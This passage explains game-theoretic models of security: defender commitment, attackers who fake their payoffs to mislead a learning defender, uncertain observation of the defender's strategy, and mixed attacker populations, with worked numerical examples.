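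According to *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, many later versions of FlipIt assume that the attacker sees the defender's moves but the defender doesn't see the attacker's. Their own version weights the near future more heavily than the distant future, so the defender benefits from being in control at the start. In the original game, the first few days don't affect the long-run average.

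### An attacker who pretends to want something else

A leader who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try to learn them by committing to one mixed strategy after another and watching which targets the attacker chooses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can exploit this learning by behaving as if it had different payoffs.

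In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 whichever target is hit, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses anything.

If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A 3/4 of the time and B 1/4 of the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3/4 from either target, breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A. The defender's expected payoff is −1/4.

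Suppose instead that the attacker always acts as if A were worth only 1, the same as B. The defender then learns to guard each target half the time. When the attacker attacks A, its expected payoff is 3/2 and the defender's is −1/2.

The defender would also get −1/2 in the simultaneous game, so the deception eliminates its first-mover advantage. The attacker gets twice the 3/4 it would get in the simultaneous game or as an honest follower. In effect, the attacker has become the leader at an earlier stage by committing to false preferences, to which the defender responds.

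Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker always has a best lie that leads the defender to play its maximin strategy. This makes the learning pointless, because the defender could have computed that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker. In typical cases, one such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. Their result assumes that the attacker keeps up the lie throughout the game, and it ignores what either side gains or loses while the defender is learning. The deception is therefore most plausible for a single attacker who expects a long contest. A criminal who attacks once has little reason to give up a good target so that later criminals will find weaker defences.

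The defender can respond by committing to a policy, a rule that specifies what it will do for each set of preferences it might learn. For example, it could guard B slightly less often than the learned strategy recommends. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets only about 1/2. But under this simple rule an honest attacker would also switch to B, where the guard is present only about a quarter of the time, and the defender would do even worse than if it had believed the lie.

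Gan and colleagues therefore give a method for finding a better policy when the defender can list the attacker's possible preferences. For each attacker on the list, the method takes the ratio of the defender's payoff to the payoff she could have got if that attacker were honest. It then chooses the policy that makes the lowest ratio as high as possible. This policy also gives every attacker on the list a reason to be honest. In random games, ignoring deception usually reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss was much larger when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposite to the defender's, because all the others could then imitate that one. The best policy recovered much of this loss. With such a policy, the defender is again the leader, provided that the attacker knows the policy.

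### How to read the order from a real case

A real case usually involves several decisions, and the side that moves first may differ from one pair of decisions to the next. In the model in *Vulnerability and Defence*, a tank team commits to a protection strategy before drones attack, but the paper also describes the team as taking countermeasures in response to the drones, which suggests that the attacker leads. Both descriptions make sense, because the team assigns cover to its tanks before the drones choose a target and shoots at the drones afterwards. The model includes only the assignment of cover.

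To find the order, list each decision, when the person making it can still change it, and who else knows of it by the time they act. A phishing attack on a company might look like this:

| Decision | When it can still change | Who else knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up its email filter | At any time, though it may stay the same for months | Attackers who have sent test messages know part of it |
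| The attacker writes a message | Until the attacker sends it | The employee, once it arrives |
| The employee types a password into a fake page | Until the employee submits it | The attacker, at once |
| The attacker uses the stolen password | At any time while it works | Perhaps nobody |
| The company resets the password | At any time | The attacker, at the next failed login |

A leader's choice must be binding and known to the other side. The company is therefore the leader in choosing the filter if the attacker has tested it and the company won't change it before the real message arrives. If the attacker can't learn anything about the filter, that part of the game is simultaneous. The attacker leads the employee, who sees the message before deciding. The theft and the resets resemble FlipIt, except that the attacker can find out about a reset while the company may never find out about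 the theft.

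## What should a defender do when it cannot tell whether it is being watched?

A defender who lists who knows about each decision will often be unsure what the attacker knows about the defence. In many games this uncertainty does no harm, because the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. The choice is hard when the two strategies differ, as in the earlier game with four targets and one resource that covers them in fixed pairs.

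### What a wrong guess costs

In that game, the best commitment is to cover the first pair of targets half the time, and the Nash strategy is to cover it all the time. Suppose that an attacker who doesn't watch always expects the Nash defence and so attacks target 2. The defender's expected payoffs are then:

| Defence | Attacker watches | Attacker doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| Best commitment | 9.5 | −2.5 |
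| Nash defence | −2 | −2 |

A defender who wrongly assumes that the attacker is watching gets 0.5 less than it could have had. One who wrongly assumes that the attacker isn't watching gets 11.5 less. If the attacker watches with probability p, the commitment is better when

9.5p − 2.5(1 − p) > −2,

which means p > 1/24, or about 4.2%. A defender who thinks there is even a 5% chance that someone is watching should therefore use the commitment.

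The threshold is this low because committing gains much more when the attacker watches than it loses when the attacker doesn't. If the gain is G and the loss is L, the threshold is L/(L + G), here 0.5/12. It is much higher in the single-facility example with security at a price of 12. An operator who leaves the facility open expects to lose 10 whether or not the attacker watches. Securing it 60% of the time costs 7.2 and deters an attacker who is watching. But an attacker who assumes that the facility is open will strike anyway, which raises the expected cost to 7.2 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.2. Compared with leaving the facility open, the operator saves 2.8 if the attacker watches and loses 1.2 if it doesn't, so the operator should pay for security only if the chance of being watched is above 1.2/4, or 30%.

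In the four-target game, the threshold changes only slightly if the defender allows a margin for the attacker's errors. If the defender covers the first pair 40% of the time instead of 50%, the payoffs in the first row become 9.4 and −2.6, and the threshold rises from 1/24 to 1/20.

These calculations assume that an attacker who doesn't watch always expects the Nash defence, even when the defender has good reason to use something else. A cleverer attacker could do the same arithmetic and anticipate the commitment without seeing it.

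### Letting chance decide whether the attacker observes

Korzhyk and colleagues proposed a four-stage game that removes this simplification, and Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) developed an algorithm for it in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*.

1. Chance decides whether the attacker will observe the defender's mixed strategy. The probability that it will is p.
2. The defender chooses a mixed strategy without knowing what chance decided.
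3. The attacker chooses a target, either after seeing the defender's probabilities or without seeing them.
4. The defender draws the actual deployment, and both sides get their payoffs.

The game tree splits at the top into two halves, one in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy and one in which it doesn't. The defender can't tell which half it is in, so its decision points in the two halves form one information set. In the observed half, the attacker has a separate decision point for every mixed strategy the defender could choose. In the other half, all the attacker's decision points lie in one information set. If p is the probability that the attacker observes the strategy, this is the ordinary Stackelberg game when p = 1 and the simultaneous game when p = 0.

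In equilibrium, an attacker who cannot observe the defender still has correct expectations about its strategy. This leaves the threshold in the four-target game at 1/24. Covering the first pair all the time instead of half the time raises the defender's payoff by 1/2 whether the attack falls on target 1 or target 2, so the choice of an attacker who cannot observe doesn't matter. If the attacker does observe, the same change moves the attack from target 1 to target 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by a further 12. Committing to cover the first pair half the time is therefore better when 12p > 1/2, or p > 1/24.

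The payoffs do change. Above the threshold, an attacker who can't see the defence works out that the defender covers the first pair half the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1 and 2. If p is 5%, the defender's expected payoff in the model can be anywhere from −1.9, if all such attackers choose target 2, to 9.5, if they all choose target 1. So a small chance of being watched makes the commitment credible even to attackers who can't see it, but doesn't guarantee that the defender benefits.

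Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the best commitment in a game is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium strategy in the model for every value of p. The defender gains nothing by switching, because no other commitment does better if the attacker observes, and the strategy is already a best response if the attacker doesn't. The company with two unequal servers can therefore monitor A two-thirds of the time without estimating p.

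### When the defender should randomise between policies

In some games, no single mixed strategy is an equilibrium choice. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

In the simultaneous game, the leader plays Up and Down equally often, the follower does the same with Left and Right, and the leader gets 0.5. If the follower can observe the leader's strategy, the leader can instead play Up with probability 8/9. The follower is then willing to choose Far left, which gives the leader about 9.11. The leader does equally well by playing Down with probability 8/9, to which the follower replies with Far right.

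Now suppose the follower observes the probabilities 99% of the time. If the leader always used the policy that favours Up, a follower who couldn't observe would choose Far left or Left. Against both, Down gives the leader a higher payoff than Up. The leader would therefore gain by switching to the policy that favours Down, because a follower who observed the switch would give it the same payoff as before and one who didn't would give it a higher payoff. The same reasoning rules out always favouring Down.

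In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a coin to choose between the two policies. This is different from playing Up half the time. An observant follower learns which policy the coin selected and responds to it, so the leader still gets about 9.11. An unobservant follower knows only that Up and Down are equally likely overall, and mixes between Left and Right. A security manager could do something similar by privately choosing between two patrol policies in January and keeping to the chosen one all year.

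### Alternating between two solvers

The defender has infinitely many mixed strategies, so nobody can write out the whole game and give it to a standard solver. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's algorithm instead builds up a short list of useful strategies.

1. Start with any finite list of policies, such as the leader's pure strategies.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the leader has to choose from the list. Each payoff is a weighted average, with weight p on what happens if the follower observes the policy and 1 − p on what happens if not.
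3. Take the unobservant follower's strategy from this equilibrium and find the leader's best policy against it, considering all possible policies.
4. If this policy gives the leader no more than the equilibrium did, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 3 needs only a small change to the linear programs described earlier. If the unobservant follower plays k with probability q(k), replace the leader's payoff R(i, j) with

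p·R(i, j) + (1 − p)·Σ q(k)·R(i, k)

and leave the follower's payoffs alone. The leader then solves an ordinary commitment problem.

In the example above, the list starts with Up and Down. In the first equilibrium the leader mixes them equally, and step 3 adds the policy that favours Up. In the second equilibrium the leader always uses that policy and the unobservant follower plays Left, so step 3 adds the policy that favours Down. In the third equilibrium the leader mixes the two added policies equally. Step 3 finds no better policy, so the algorithm stops.

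The procedure always stops, because each new policy is a corner of a region where one particular reply is best for the follower, and there are finitely many corners. There is also always an equilibrium in which the leader mixes over no more policies than it has pure strategies.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr tested the algorithm on games with 15 pure strategies per player. Some had uniformly random payoffs, and others came from GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game. The algorithm needed very few rounds, and the leader very rarely had to randomise between policies. The leader's payoff generally rose with p. The leader's equilibrium strategy was very often a Nash strategy of the original game and quite often a Stackelberg strategy. In many of the GAMUT games it was both, so the leader didn't need to know p. This was much less common with uniformly random payoffs.

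These were not security games, so we can learn little from the frequencies about how often a real defender faces the problem. A more useful finding is that in some families of games the best strategy stays the same over wide ranges of p, so a defender may need only a rough estimate. In the four-target game, for example, the best strategy is the same whether the chance of being watched is 10% or 90%.

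The defender has to supply p, which Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr acknowledge is a drawback. They also leave open what happens if the defender can influence p, for example by publishing its patrol policy. In the model, the attacker sees the defender's probabilities either perfectly or not at all, which leaves out attackers who work from a few observations.

### A mixed population of attackers

Many organisations face a stream of attackers, of whom some watch and some don't. The probability p can then stand for the share who watch. If the others have fixed beliefs, the defender can treat the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader knows how common each type of follower is but not which type it will meet. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) gives the standard formula. In the notation used here, the defender chooses x to maximise

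Σ μ(θ)·D(x, r_θ(x)),

where μ(θ) is the share of type θ and r_θ(x) is that type's best response.

An attacker that doesn't watch fits into this formula as a type whose payoffs don't depend on the real defence. Its payoff for each target is the one it expects under its own beliefs, so it attacks the same target whatever x is.

What these attackers believe can matter a great deal. Suppose that everyone who attacks the company's two servers without watching assumes that the sensor spends half its time on each, and so chooses A. At a coverage of 2/3 or more, those who do watch choose B. If their share is w and the coverage of A is c, the company expects to lose

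w·c + (1 − w)·3(1 − c).

| Share who watch | Best coverage of A | Expected loss | Expected loss at a coverage of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

When fewer than 75% of attackers watch, the company does best to leave the sensor on A permanently. This is consistent with the theorem that 2/3 is right whether or not attackers observe, because the theorem assumes that attackers who can't observe still anticipate the equilibrium defence. Leaving the sensor on A exploits attackers who guess badly. If all attackers started watching, the company would lose 1 per attack, compared with 0.75 at a coverage of 3/4.

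*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) applies the same kind of model to a web application that could run in four configurations, using PHP or Python with one of two databases. It assumes three types of attacker: "script kiddies" with little skill (15%), database hackers (35%) and mainstream hackers (50%). Each type could exploit the published software flaws that matched its skills. The best strategy used the two PostgreSQL configurations equally often and gave the defender a payoff of −3.25, compared with −5 for using all four equally often.

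The shares came from expert judgement, so Sengupta and colleagues tested how errors in them would affect the results. They varied each share from zero to double its assumed value and adjusted the others to match. Errors in the shares of database and mainstream hackers made no difference, because those attackers kept using the same attacks. Underestimating the share of script kiddies, the smallest group, led to strategies far from the best one. A defender can use this kind of test to find out which share is worth measuring.

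Their model assumes that all three types of attacker learn the switching probabilities before they attack, which seems least likely for the script kiddies. A modeller could split each type into those who watch and those who don't, but would then need data on how many of each type watch.

### Measuring how many attackers watch

The company can estimate the share of attackers who watch by changing its defence and seeing whether the attacks change. This is better than counting scans, since many scans are automatic and don't affect the choice of target. Suppose the company covers A 60% of the time in some randomly chosen months and 75% in the others, leaving attackers enough time to notice. Those who watch will attack A in the 60% months and B in the 75% months. If 80% of attacks fall on A at the lower coverage and 50% at the higher, about 30% of attackers are responding to the defence. With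 100 attacks in each group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the estimate is imprecise but still shows that the share is well above a threshold such as 1/24.

This assumes that the other attackers behave the same way in both groups of months. The company should also compare the total number of attacks, because attackers who give up or go elsewhere don't appear in the percentages. A company with too few attacks to compare could pool data with similar firms, or put visible signs of monitoring on a random half of its decoy machines and compare how many intruders each half attracts.

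The defender should also weight attackers by what is at stake when it estimates these shares, since a count dominated by harmless automated probes would be misleading. Suppose only 1% of attackers in the four-target game watch, but every payoff is ten times larger when one of them attacks. The commitment then gains 0.01 × 10 × 11.5 = 1.15 on average from those who watch and loses 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 on the rest, so it is worth using even though 1% is below the threshold.

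A defender can also learn over repeated rounds. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies leaders who know the followers' possible payoffs but must learn how common each type of follower is. Like methods that learn an attacker's payoffs, this one is vulnerable to attackers who deliberately behave like another type.

### Five checks for a published model

Before using a model's advice, a defender can ask:

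1. What does the attacker see: the actual deployment, the probabilities behind it, or neither?
2. What does it cost the attacker to look, in money, time and risk?
3. How long does the information stay true?
4. Can the attacker act on it, by switching targets, changing methods or giving up?
5. If the model is wrong about any of these, how does the best defence change?

Some models assume that attackers know the defender's strategy even where they would have little chance to observe it. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models a defender who commits to a mixed strategy for moving its drones and an attacker who best-responds to it. The attacker doesn't know where the defending drones are, but to best-respond it must know the probabilities of their movements. When a city deploys drones against an imminent attack, the attacker has no history of daily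 patrols from which to learn those probabilities, so it would need a leak or a copy of the planning software.

The earlier example from *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, with two routes and one perfect sensor, is simple enough that we can apply all five checks to it. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, and a detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1.

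**What the attacker sees.** The defender can fix the sensor on one route or toss a coin. An attacker who sees nothing and expects a coin toss attacks along both routes. The defender's expected payoffs are:

| Defence | Attacker sees the sensor | Attacker knows only the policy | Attacker sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensor | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the defender tosses a coin, seeing the sensor raises the attacker's payoff from 2 to 3. The attacker should therefore look only if the delay, the risk of getting caught and any expense together reduce its payoff by less than 1.

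How much the attacker gains by looking depends on how long what it saw stays true. Suppose the defender sometimes tosses the coin again, and let s be the probability that it doesn't do so between the attacker's look and the attack. The route where the attacker saw the sensor is then worth 1 − 2s to the attacker, and the other route is worth 1 + 2s. If s is below 1/2, both routes are still worth attacking, so the attacker does what it would have done without looking and the defender gets 0. If s is above 1/2, the attacker uses only the other route and the defender gets −s. If the attacker needs a day between looking and attacking, the defender can bring s down to 1/2 by tossing the coin again at random times, every 35 hours on average. If looking also reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2, it is worthwhile only when s is above 0.6, so tossing the coin every 47 hours on average is enough.

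The answer depends partly on whether the attacker can act on what it observes. A worm that tries every route will use both routes whether or not its author knows where the sensor is. The defender then gets 0 with either defence, so it gains nothing by moving the sensor.

If the attacker sees the sensor, both defences yield −1, so a model that assumes this gives no reason to prefer the coin toss. But the coin toss is at least as good in every column of the table, so the defender can choose it without knowing which column applies. The coin toss gains 1 only when the attacker knows the policy but not the sensor's position, so if moving the sensor has a cost, the defender needs a rough estimate of how likely that is. If the chance is 20%, the coin toss is worth using as long as moving the sensor costs less than 0.2 per attack.

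The last check can also be the quickest to run. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* reports that the best places for sensors on the MiR100 robot didn't depend on what the attacker knew, so the robot's operator could skip the other four checks. On the Unguard web application, the best places did depend on the attacker's knowledge, so an operator would have to estimate how likely each kind of attacker is and compare the losses, as in the four-target game.
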